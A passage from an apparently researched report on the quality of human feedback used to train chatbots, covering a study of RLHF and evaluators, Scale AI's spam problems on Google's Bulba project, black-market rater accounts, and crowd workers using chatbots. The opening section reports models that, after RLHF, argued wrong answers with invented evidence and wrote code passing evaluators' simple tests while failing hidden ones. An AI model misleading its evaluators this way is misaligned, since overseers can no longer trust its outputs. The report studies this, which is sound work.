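The evaluators were fairly well qualified. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and kept 35 after a training round. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten. They paid more for correct judgements, such as $3 rather than $1.50 on the reading task.

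The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One learned from a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

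| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the answers after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there cannot come from a change in which questions it failed. With the reward model based on similar arguments, evaluators' overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

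The evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, at 558 seconds compared with 540. But the trained model's errors had become harder to catch in a short inspection. It argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator thought of. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed more visibly.

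### How closely this matches contract rating

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had easier conditions than Google's raters in some respects. They had training, rewards for correct judgements, and the relevant passage on the screen, and the work was within their competence. Someone judging a drug dose in three minutes without medical training would probably miss more mistakes. But Google's raters could search the web, and they often compared two answers, where a contradiction can reveal a mistake that neither answer would reveal alone. The study tested only judgements of whether a single answer was correct, using small models of about seven billion parameters.

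It is also unclear how much the reading model could have improved. The researchers list only the question and the two options as its input during training, although some of the model's arguments appear to quote the passage. If the model could not read the passage, training had little chance of making it more accurate and was likely to make it more persuasive instead.

The study is limited evidence about the effects of haste, because the researchers never varied the time limits. One of the two reward models for the reading task was trained on judgements made without any time limit. Wrong answers became 24 points more convincing with that reward model, compared with 23.5 points with the one trained on Chatbot Arena's preferences. A model can therefore become misleading even if its training labels weren't rushed. The reading task does show that people with three minutes miss many of the errors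 that such a model makes. If a developer keeps sending its newest model's answers to raters, with the same few minutes for each, the labels may get worse even though the raters work as hard as before.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the programming model that earned its reward only by passing all the tests for a problem. This version wrote more correct programs and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. Training the same starting model on the same task with a superficial check had mainly produced programs that looked better. A computer can run 34 tests almost as easily as two, but thoroughly checking an answer about chemotherapy requires a person with the right knowledge and enough time.

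## Scale AI's work for Google, 2023–2024: unqualified experts and spam

Google tried to buy expert knowledge from Scale AI through a program called Bulba Experts, whose contractors were supposed to be authorities in their fields. In June 2025 Sam Blum, citing internal Scale documents and former contractors, reported in the business magazine Inc. that spam had overrun the program. "Bulba" was a code name for Bard, according to ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), a commentary that quotes Blum's article.

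The problems lasted from March 2023 to April 2024. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, which summarizes Blum's findings, gives the duration as 11 months, but it is 13, or 14 if both end months count in full. AllMind AI's *Scale AI’s Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google* gives the same two dates, so the error is probably in the count rather than the dates.

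### From Google to the contractor

Google hired Scale, which found contractors through Remotasks and Outlier, two platforms it owned. Scale's Allocations team decided who worked on which project, and queue managers reviewed and approved the results.

The chain was fairly short because Scale owned everything between Google and the contractors, but the contractors could see little of it. According to *A Scale AI Subsidiary Targeted Small Businesses for Data* (2024), an earlier Inc. article, the Remotasks website did not mention Scale. Scale said it had kept the platform separate to protect its customers' confidentiality. It acknowledged the connection elsewhere, for example in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), a public statement it made six months into the Bulba period.

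The platforms were also very large. Inc. saw screenshots of a Remotasks chat channel with 461,000 members and an Outlier channel with 107,000. Many members may have been inactive or in both channels, but Scale could hardly have known its raters individually. In 2019, by contrast, Scale began its work for OpenAI by teaching the task to a small group of trusted raters.

### Degrees that nobody checked

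A former queue manager at Remotasks told Inc. that clients required certain degrees for some projects, but "there were no verification checks". A former contributor also said that the work often called for advanced degrees that many contributors lacked, and that Scale "just hired everybody who could breathe". These are two people's recollections, and neither person estimated what share of Bulba contractors were unqualified.

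The queue manager also complained that many contractors were not native English speakers. This is a separate problem from lacking a degree, because a chemist who writes awkward English may still judge an answer about chemistry better than a fluent writer without a degree.

Scale probably added checks over time, since ArnoldIT quotes a former contributor as saying that it had "no authentication at the beginning". By October 2026 Outlier was asking freelancers for identity documents and face video, according to complaints that the privacy group noyb filed in four European countries. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) adds that the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, including some that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that Scale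 rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. No regulator had found wrongdoing. Face scans can show who is working, and keystroke records may show that they pasted in their answer, but neither shows whether they have the expertise the task requires.

A shortage of experts is one possible reason Scale AI put unqualified people on a project for experts. A Scale AI job advertisement describes an allocation team that matches contributors with work they are qualified for and balances the supply of work and workers. These two aims conflict when a large client wants more expert labor than the company can find. HackerNoon's *Meta's $14B Bet on Scale AI Backfires, Triggers AI Trust Crisis* attributes the compromises to pressure to serve major clients during the boom that followed ChatGPT.

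casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, an essay on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's website, gives a less charitable explanation. It accuses Scale of deliberately mismatching workers and tasks to justify low pay. It also cites a year-long investigation by the news organization Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" had sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. If this also happened on Bulba, a shortage of experts can't be the whole explanation. But the investigation covered recruitment around the world, and idle experts are not proof of a deliberate policy. A vendor that recruits in a hurry and keeps poor records could end up with both unused experts and unqualified people doing expert work.

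Weak vetting would have been just as harmful if Google had hired the contractors itself, but subcontracting made Scale responsible for enforcing Google's degree requirement. Each degree check could leave Scale with one fewer person to do the work. ArnoldIT blames Google's managers for failing to supervise their subcontractor. That may be fair, but what Google checked or knew at the time is not public.

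### What counted as spam

The internal documents defined spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Incorrect information is much harder to catch than gibberish because the reviewer needs to know the subject. If Scale hadn't verified its contractors' expertise, it needed reviewers who knew enough to catch their mistakes, and one queue manager could not be an expert in every field.

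The definition of spam also covers both dishonest and unqualified contractors. Someone who sincerely gives a wrong answer about tax law has submitted spam, just like someone who types nonsense to collect the fee. But a vendor can deal with the honest contractor by assigning different work, while a dishonest one will probably cheat on the next project too.

"Thought processes" presumably means the reasoning that contractors had to write out, which a chatbot can produce fluently in seconds. Rollet (2025), in *Scale AI documents show Google extensively using ChatGPT*, reported for Business Insider that Google was using ChatGPT to improve its own chatbot. The aim, quoted in the headline, was to "Make it BETTER than GPT". A contractor who pasted in reasoning from ChatGPT was therefore selling Google the output of the product it wanted to beat, which made the data an especially poor purchase.

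There was so much AI-generated text that supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect it. Such tools are probably unreliable, and even a reliable one would not catch false claims in text that contractors wrote themselves.

### Eight hundred spammers and too few reviewers

The former queue manager recalled that the Allocations team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, where they spammed all the tasks. Landymore attributes this number to the manager's memory, not to a document, so it may be a rough guess. It is unclear whether Allocations knew they were spammers when it assigned them.

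Even a much smaller group could have overwhelmed the reviewers. If each of the 800 submitted five tasks a day and each task took ten minutes to review, checking everything would take about 667 hours a day, or full-time work for 83 reviewers. The manager told Inc. that people could get away with "totally submitting garbage" because there weren't enough staff to track them down.

Many spammers therefore got paid. "People made so much money," the former contributor said.

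A vendor can try to protect itself by paying only for accepted work. Remotasks did this on another project, Bulba Ice, which collected spreadsheets of sales and appointments from small businesses in early 2024 for an undisclosed client. The project provides no direct evidence about expert judgements, but it shows how Remotasks reviewed work during the same period.

Dawn Alderson, who owns a hair salon near Philadelphia, submitted five datasets. Remotasks accepted three and paid her $2,100. Encouraged, she produced 37 more over a weekend in January. In April she learned that Remotasks had rejected all 37 because they repeated certain questions. She says a manager had told her this was allowed. One manager was answering questions from more than a thousand contractors. Another participant, who filed a whistleblower report, could see no difference between the datasets that Remotasks accepted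 and those it rejected.

Scale said that it had received more submissions than expected, had told each participant where they stood and had paid in full for all eligible datasets. Several participants disputed this. The delay alone harmed data quality, because Alderson repeated what the reviewers considered a mistake 37 times and heard about it only after the project had ended. If contractors can't tell why some work earns $700 and other work earns nothing, they may reasonably decide to submit as much as possible and take less care over each piece.

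### Excluding whole countries

Internal memos and guidelines also told staff to reject or remove contractors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which excerpts a later Business Insider investigation, confirms that, to curb cheating, Scale barred users in some countries from projects.

Blocking contractors by country is easy and may reduce spam if much of it comes from one place, but it also removes every honest expert who lives there. A doctor in Nairobi loses access because of what other people in Kenya did, while an unqualified contractor in an allowed country stays.

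Some contractors whom Scale had caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Because raters who are honest about their location leave and those who hide it can continue, the people still working from an excluded country are disproportionately willing to deceive the platform.

In March 2024, near the end of the Bulba period, Remotasks shut off access to its platform in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, according to Gold's summary of reporting by Rest of World. Two of the three countries were also on the list in the Bulba documents. In casilli.fr's *New Report by AFP*, Scale acknowledges reducing its presence in Kenya but says that it closed accounts for breaking internal rules and paid for all completed tasks. Kenyan workers say that it still owed them money. It is not clear whether spam on Bulba contributed to the decision to shut off access.

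### Lists of cheats, and of people wrongly banned

Scale also kept records on individual contractors. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had left some of these records in Google Docs that anyone could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that listed personal email addresses next to labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was called "Good and Bad Folks" and another "move all cheating taskers". The exposed files covered thousands of contractors.

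Other documents listed contractors whom Scale had "mistakenly banned" while some spammers were getting paid. Such bans hurt the data as well as the contractors, because each wrongly banned expert leaves more work for everyone else, including any spammers Scale has missed.

An outsider can't tell from the lists how often either mistake occurred. A "cheating" label records someone's conclusion, and an outsider can't judge whether it was right without the evidence behind it. Contractors also said anyone with the link could edit some of the documents, so a stranger could have changed who was labeled a cheat. Even Scale would have had trouble using such a file to check its own decisions.

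### How much of it reached Google

Scale told Inc. that the story contained "so many inaccuracies, it's hard to keep track". The company said the documents showed that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

The documents support part of that reply. They show that Scale looked for spam, defined it and told staff how to stop it. They also show that a great deal of spam arrived, but they can't establish how much went unnoticed, because they record only the spam that someone noticed. HackerNoon quotes project logs about contractors whose "transparently shoddy work" had "managed to evade detection". Scale evidently discovered this work at some point, and if it did so before delivery, its reply could still be true.

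Suppose contractors submit 1,000 pieces of work, 300 of them spam, and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the honest work. If reviewers catch 90% of the spam, 30 of the 695 pieces the client receives are spam, or about 4%. If they catch only half, 150 of 815 are spam, or about 18%. In both cases, the vendor's files would contain a lot of rejected spam and its staff would remember being overwhelmed.

Reviewers probably caught gibberish more often than plausible mistakes or fluent generated text, so the bad work that got through was probably not typical of the bad work submitted. Removing 90% of the spam would therefore not necessarily remove 90% of the harm, because developers are most likely to train on errors that look like good work.

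Google could have discarded bad data after delivery, as Lambert says buyers commonly do with early batches. To find out how much remained, qualified people would have to check a random sample of the delivered work. No such audit is public. The Inc. article only raises the question of whether unqualified workers had "muddied" Google's data. Landymore wonders whether the spam could help explain the poor quality of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, but gives no evidence of a link.

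Google broke with Scale after Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025. The purchase gave Google an obvious reason to leave, because Scale handled its confidential projects and Meta was a competitor. Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI, another of Meta's competitors, was cutting ties within days of the investment. AllMind AI suggests that the Bulba spam was probably also a factor in Google's decision, though it was more than a year old by then.

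## The trade in rater accounts: who is really doing the work

Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024, but people there kept working for its sister platform, Outlier, under the names of account holders in Canada and Italy. Two reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, went undercover in the online market for such accounts. They reported their findings in *Scams and Shadow Workers*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems.

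### Accounts for sale and for rent

The reporters first posed as Bartolome, a resident of Spain. An advertisement on Facebook led them to a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, run by someone with a Kenyan phone number who offered verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. A member called Felix wanted Bartolome's address, phone number and photo ID so that he could open a Spanish account, either to use or to sell. He said he prepared ten such accounts for work each day. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked for the ID, so they never learned whether the application would have succeeded.

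Another member, Rehan, offered the reporters an account for $70 that he said paid $35 an hour. After they paid, he asked for another $30 for a piece of software, and they paid that too. When he then asked for $50 more, they gave up, having spent $100 without seeing an account.

The reporters then posed as Tudor, a Romanian account holder offering 40% of the earnings to someone who would do his work. Six people in Kenya replied. One of them, Victor, said he trained language models in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and showed the reporters a Canadian account he had used the week before. He called Tudor's offer "not bad", though the Canadian account holder gave him 50%. Jonathan, a mathematics specialist in Nairobi, sent images showing the dates and project names of his work on an Italian account.

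A man called Mugo offered a whole team. He said they had worked on mathematics, physics, chemistry and generative AI accounts until Outlier blocked 40 of the accounts, and that he couldn't work out how it had caught him. Nobody confirmed the number, and AlgorithmWatch doubted his claim to be a project coordinator at Remotasks, which no longer operated in Kenya. Victor, Jonathan and Mugo were all looking for work and had a reason to exaggerate, so Victor's and Jonathan's screenshots are better evidence than Mugo's figure, though screenshots can be forged.

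The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be sure the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that the company monitors behavior and investigates suspicious accounts. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier had noticed it banning many more people, which fits Mugo's story. The identity check alone might not have stopped Felix, who planned to rely on a real resident with genuine documents.

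A worker using someone else's account adds a subcontracting layer that the developer does not know about. Account sharing is therefore more direct evidence about the distance between developer and worker than hurried or badly paid work is, because a developer could also impose those conditions on its own staff. Subcontracting chains can be hard to follow even when every party is legitimate. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of data work on three continents, describes a worker in France who checked whether an American company's voice assistant had understood its users. A Chinese platform had posted the job on a Japanese website and recruited through a Spanish subcontractor, while a contractor in Italy managed the daily work.

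### How large the trade is

Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to AI training accounts, some real and some fake, according to passages quoted by Briefly. Sellers also advertised on WhatsApp and Telegram. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider alerted it. Scale's internal documents show it had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

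The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of affected labels, because one seller can advertise in many groups and some advertised accounts, perhaps including Rehan's, do not exist. Fortune (2025) describes a similar Facebook trade in Uber and DoorDash accounts, some for as little as $65. Uber passengers can compare the driver with the photograph in the app, but a developer who receives a preference label has no similar way to check who produced it.

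*How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) draws on surveys of online freelancers in which 21% of respondents said they had done at least one of three things: hired local workers in the past week to do online work for a client, hired family or friends to do so, or at some point used an account that belonged to someone else or that several people shared. This figure probably overstates account sharing, because a designer who pays a cousin to help with a job has not necessarily shared an account. The samples were also small, came from a limited number of countries and were not representative. No comparable figure for AI training seems to exist.

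### Why people work under another name

Pay depends heavily on where a worker appears to live. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 International Labour Organization report that compared earnings on the same international platforms. Workers averaged $4.70 an hour in North America, $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia, and $1.33 in Africa. Part of the gap arises because clients reserve some of the best-paid tasks for workers in particular countries.

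At those averages, an African worker who used a North American account and kept 40% of the earnings would make $1.88 an hour, more than the African average. With a European account, 40% would be only $1.20. That can still be worth taking if the platform is closed to workers in the person's own country, who would otherwise earn nothing there. The figures cover many kinds of small tasks, and training chatbots can pay much more, so the difference in dollars may also be larger.

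The country on an account can also determine whether its owner is paid in money at all. In 2019, Moreschi, Pereira and Cozman surveyed 149 Brazilians for *The Brazilian Workers in Amazon Mechanical Turk*. These workers could not have their earnings paid into a bank account, so Amazon gave them credit for its American website. Many used it to buy gift cards and resold them, typically getting about $8.50 for a $10 card and then losing another 8% in payment fees, which left about $7.80 of every $10 earned. The survey does not report account sharing, but it shows why workers in this position would value an account from a country with bank transfers, even for identical work.

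One platform gave Venezuelan workers access to only 10% of the tasks in its international projects, partly to diversify its workforce and partly because it considered their work unsatisfactory. According to *Where does AI come from?*, some workers wrote scripts to get around this quota or disguised their location. Many believed that workers in countries such as Colombia earned more for the same tasks. Tubaro and colleagues also found Venezuelans posing as residents of neighboring countries to reach more tasks, which they understood to be better paid.

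Researchers attributed the quality problems mainly to power cuts, slow internet and old computers. Workers who give a false address still face these problems. If a Venezuelan working as a Colombian loses the connection halfway through a task, the platform will attribute the problem to a careless Colombian and may draw the wrong conclusion about both countries.

Arbitrary bans give people a reason to want a spare account. For *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, Posada interviewed 38 workers in 2021, most of them Venezuelan, on three platforms he calls Tasksource, Workerhub and Clickrating. The platforms could suspend an account without explanation, and workers they expelled lost any money they had not yet collected. *Microwork in Brazil* (Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli, 2023) reports a survey of 477 workers, in which 67.6% of those who had had tasks rejected never received a reason.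 Someone who depends on this income and can lose it overnight may see a second account as insurance, even if they use the first honestly.

Others borrow an identity because they are too young. In *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), freelancers describe using adults' identity documents to open accounts before they were 18. Upwork, where OpenAI found many of its early raters, is one of the platforms with this age limit. One participant in the study had a friend in the United States help him appear to be based there.

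### Relatives, neighbors and trusted sellers

Much account sharing does not involve criminal networks. Posada found families working under a single account and individuals with several. In one household, María and her husband Rogelio worked more or less full time for Workerhub on two computers, and three of their four children took over while they rested or cooked lunch. Only two of the four children were adults, so at least one of the three who helped was a minor. It is unclear whether the family used one account or several, but either way the platform could not have identified which family member did a task from the name on it.

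Workers also get help from outside their households. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024), a Brazilian worker says a neighbor helped her take photographs for her platform. In Madagascar, some workers with good reputations win tasks on international platforms and pass them to relatives and friends, who work in living rooms or internet cafés. A client who chose a worker for that reputation may get work done by someone with no record.

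Even the trade in accounts can depend on trust. Eduardo, a Clickrating worker, told Posada about a colleague who paid $100 for ten accounts and received nothing. The administrators of their private group already had the seller's address and tracked her down. She had lost electricity and couldn't transfer the accounts, and the buyer got the money back. The group checked members' identity documents against the national electoral register and asked for references. Rehan's victims had no such protection, and it may be why workers pay $3 to $5 a month to belong to groups like Eduardo's.

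When several people use one account, its history no longer reflects any one person's work. The platforms Posada studied sometimes gave a worker the same item twice and banned the worker from the task if the answers differed. Two siblings sharing an account could fail this test by disagreeing, even if both worked carefully.

### A false name and a good label

A hidden worker may be better at the job than the account holder. Tubaro and colleagues surveyed 214 Venezuelans and found that 63% had a university degree, often in engineering or computing. Viana Braz and colleagues interviewed 15 Brazilians, 13 of whom had a degree. These workers did mostly simple tasks such as tagging images, and most may never have shared an account. But their education makes it plausible that someone like Victor knows mathematics and chemistry, in which case the work he submits under a Canadian's name may be good.

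He also has a reason to do the work well. Victor told the reporters that quality was what mattered, and that people who submitted poor work got their accounts suspended. Hidden workers cannot easily appeal against a suspension, so they may take more care than registered raters to avoid attention. This would help the developer if the platform's reviewers can recognise good work. If the reviewers mainly notice unusual answers, workers would avoid attention by giving the expected answer, even when it is wrong. A suspension also matters less to someone running 40 accounts than to a rater with only one.

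No published study appears to compare labels from shared accounts with labels from accounts used only by their holders, so it is unknown how often sharing makes individual labels worse. It is easier to work out how sharing undermines what a developer can infer from the labels.

### Labels from the wrong country

Jonathan's location matters little if he was checking calculations on his Italian account, because a mathematics problem has the same answer in Nairobi and Rome. It matters a great deal when a developer asks whether an Italian sentence sounds natural, or pays Italian raters to find out what Italians think.

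Suppose a chatbot can give two answers to a question about what adult children owe their parents. Seventy percent of Italians would choose answer A, but only 40% of Kenyans would. If people in Kenya do the work on 30% of Italian accounts, 61% of the labels recorded as Italian will favor A. The developer will think that Italians are more divided than they are. Because the platform no longer recruits in Kenya, the developer may also believe that its data contains no Kenyan opinions, when it has recorded them as Italian.

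### Expertise that belongs to somebody else

The buyer of an account takes over its past performance as well as the degree on file. Posada reports that Clickrating offered more tasks to accounts with better reputations, which kept newcomers out. A newcomer could get in by buying an account with a good reputation, and the platform would then choose the buyer's tasks based on the seller's past answers.

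The mismatch can also hide good raters. If a chemist in Nairobi does excellent work through the account of a Canadian with no training in chemistry, the developer may disregard those labels because the account lists no relevant degree. When the Canadian ends the arrangement, the account's performance drops, and nobody at the vendor can tell why or offer the chemist more work.

### One person with three votes

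Developers sometimes ask several raters to judge the same preference pair and keep the majority's choice. This helps because independent raters tend to make mistakes on different pairs. If one person runs several of the accounts, the extra votes add nothing.

If three raters each pick the better answer 75% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on about 42% of pairs (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) and exactly two are right on another 42%, so the majority is right on about 84%. Any two of them agree on 62.5% of pairs, with both right on 56.25% and both wrong on 6.25%. If one equally accurate person runs all three accounts and gives the same answer on each, agreement rises to 100%, but the majority's accuracy falls to 75%. On 1,000 pairs, the developer then gets 250 wrong labels instead of about 156.

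Two accounts are enough to do this damage, because they outvote the third rater every time.

| Who answers for the three accounts | Majority is right | Average agreement between two accounts | Pairs with a unanimous label | Unanimous labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent people | 84% | 62.5% | 44% | 96% |
| One person on two accounts, another on the third | 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 90% |
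| One person on all three | 75% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

A cautious developer might train only on unanimous labels. This works well when the three raters are independent, because the labels that remain are 96% accurate, although the developer has to discard more than half of the pairs. If one person is behind all three accounts and gives the same label from each, the developer discards nothing, one label in four is still wrong, and that person may be paid a bonus for consistency.

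The chance that one person will rate the same pair more than once depends on the size of the project. If one person controlled 40 of a project's 10,000 accounts, and the vendor assigned each pair to three accounts at random, two or more of the three would belong to that person on about one pair in 21,000. With 1,000 accounts in the project, this would happen on about one pair in 220, and with 100 accounts, on 35% of pairs. The danger is therefore greatest in projects that need a rare language or an unusual specialty, where the pool is small and excluding anyone would hurt the developer most.

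This is a worst case. Mugo said he had a team, and people working on different accounts would keep some independence, though less if he told them all how to answer. Honest raters who don't share accounts can lose some independence too. The private groups in Posada's study circulated guides in Spanish that explained the English instructions and suggested ways to finish faster. For workers who read little English, such a guide probably prevents many mistakes. But if its author has misunderstood an instruction, everyone who follows it may make the same error, and their answers will agree.

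## Raters who use chatbots: crowd-work studies and the 2026 dismissals of OpenAI contractors

Raters who work honestly under their own names can still give identical answers if they all ask the same chatbot. A rater who does this has in effect added another subcontractor, one that costs almost nothing and that the developer doesn't know about. No published study appears to measure how often raters do this when choosing between answers for an AI developer. The closest measurements come from crowd work, where researchers and companies post short paid tasks on a website for anyone eligible to take.

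### Forty-six summaries on Mechanical Turk

For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 to summarize a medical abstract of about 400 words in about 100. They took the task from an older experiment on how information gets lost when people summarize one another's summaries, so a machine-written summary would have defeated its purpose. Around June 1, 2023, 44 workers produced 46 usable summaries.

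Ready-made detectors could not reliably tell whether a person or a chatbot had written the summaries. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognized only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier on human summaries from the older experiment and on 320 that ChatGPT had produced from the same instructions. It was right 99% of the time in tests.

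The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely to be written by ChatGPT than by a person. When the researchers counted only those with a probability of at least 98%, 15 remained (33%). With so few summaries, both estimates have wide margins of error, and the stricter one could be anywhere from 20% to 45%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which the classifier did not use. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the summaries, but pasting alone proves little because many workers had copied passages from the abstract. Thirteen of the pasted summaries shared hardly any wording with the abstract, so their text must have come from somewhere else. The classifier flagged 10 of those 13 and none of the five summaries that workers had typed entirely.

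### Asking workers not to use chatbots

A larger team repeated the task weeks later on Prolific, a platform that recruits people mainly for academic research. Two members of the team worked for Prolific. The 161 workers were not told to avoid chatbots. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the journal version of the team's paper, reports that between 33% and 35% of them used one, depending on how the researchers converted the classifier's probabilities into a count.

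The team then divided 720 other workers among nine versions of the task. The researchers directly asked some workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned them that they would be monitored. Some workers saw the abstract as an image, and for others the page blocked copying and pasting. The 2023 preprint of the paper, by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, gives the result for each combination.

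With neither a request nor an obstacle, an estimated 27.6% of summaries came from chatbots. The direct request alone lowered the share to 24.0%, and the image alone lowered it to 21.5%. Workers who had both the request and an obstacle used chatbots least, at about 16%. A gentler request to summarize the abstract "in your own words" had no clear effect.

The direct request seems to have changed what workers admitted afterwards more than what they did. Among those who faced no obstacle, the share who said they had used ChatGPT fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, though these figures are rough because each group had only about 80 people. A vendor that bans chatbots and then asks its raters whether they comply may learn very little.

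### Writing a summary and choosing an answer

The researchers had picked summarizing partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. A rater who wants to avoid the work of choosing between two answers can just click on one, which is faster than asking a chatbot. A chatbot is more tempting to a rater who wants to choose well but doesn't have time to read two long answers or doesn't know the subject. The estimate of a third or more is therefore weak evidence of how often raters use chatbots to compare answers, but it is more relevant to the example answers, justifications and grading criteria that raters write.

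A privacy survey from 2025 suggests that people who use a chatbot for written answers may still answer multiple-choice questions themselves. The survey, reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), asked open and multiple-choice questions about drones. Xu and Malkin suspected 46 of the participants of using a chatbot for the open questions. Only 67% of these people passed a simple multiple-choice test of whether they had understood a paragraph, compared with 91% of the others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all got the question right when the researchers tried them. Xu and Malkin attribute the lower pass rate to the suspected users letting a chatbot write for them but clicking through the multiple-choice questions themselves, without paying attention.

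If raters behave this way, a fluent justification is poor evidence that the rater thought about the choice, yet developers rely on justifications. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset for which raters hired through a vendor had to explain 28% of their choices in writing. Auditors removed raters whose explanations were repeatedly poor, or who seemed to have pasted them or written them with AI. More than 350 raters were removed from the project for failing several quality or performance checks, a total that covers all kinds of failure, not just chatbot use. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the vendors Scale AI and Translated also took measures to keep raters from using chatbots.

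### Later estimates

Since 2023, estimates of chatbot use in crowd work have ranged from under 1% to over 80%. Much of the spread is because researchers counted different things and used different platforms.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports three studies of 928 people in total on Prolific. The researchers flagged anyone who pasted text or typed far too few characters for the length of their answer, then checked each case by hand. Xu and Malkin looked for people who copied survey questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, and added anyone who admitted using AI. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), Rilla, Werner and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development counted everyone who copied or pasted anything on one page of a pilot study. Retraction Watch's *Are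 AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of surveys that software seemed to have completed, an approach that would miss many people who use a chatbot only for help.

| Study | Platform | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Classifier's verdict on a summary | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* | Prolific, 2023 | Classifier's verdict on a summary | 33–35% |
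| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific | Any copying or pasting | 45% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, 2025 | Pasting or too few keystrokes, checked by hand | about 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | Repeated pasting, or admitted use | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | Repeated pasting, or admitted use | 84% |
| Retraction Watch | 12 survey companies | Text probably not written by a person | under 1% |
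| Retraction Watch | Mechanical Turk | Text probably not written by a person | about 16% |

The studies differ too much to show that chatbot use on Prolific fell from a third to under a tenth in two years. The 2023 workers were summarizing medical papers and had no instructions about AI. Most of the later participants were answering questions about themselves or their opinions, which are easier to answer unaided, and the researchers in the study of 928 people had taken steps to deter cheating. One answer in the data from Rilla and colleagues' laboratory included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", but their 45% is an upper limit because people also copy and paste for innocent reasons.

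In a survey of around 800 Prolific users described by Stanford GSB, about two-thirds said they had never used a chatbot to answer open-ended survey questions. The remaining third had done so at some point, but the share doing so on any given day could be much lower. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven surveys and found significantly more AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022.

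The study that reported the lowest figure has a conflict of interest. Prolific paid for it, built the detector and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon, who also worked on the 2023 experiments. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to take part, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific has not let them use the detector. Gordon thinks the flagged answers on Mechanical Turk came mostly from crude survey bots of a kind that existed long before ChatGPT.

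Xu and Malkin's 84% is based on only 49 people, with no independent proof of what any of them did. They also ran the same survey, with the same entry requirements, on Mechanical Turk and Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of these people may have been working together, or one person may have held several accounts.

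In most of these studies, researchers hired workers through a single platform with no other intermediary, so raters can start using chatbots even without a long subcontracting chain. The choice of platform appears to matter a great deal. Vendors' raters could use chatbots less than crowd workers do, because vendors often pay more and monitor people's computers. They could also use chatbots more, because their writing tasks can take hours.

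### What researchers see in their own data

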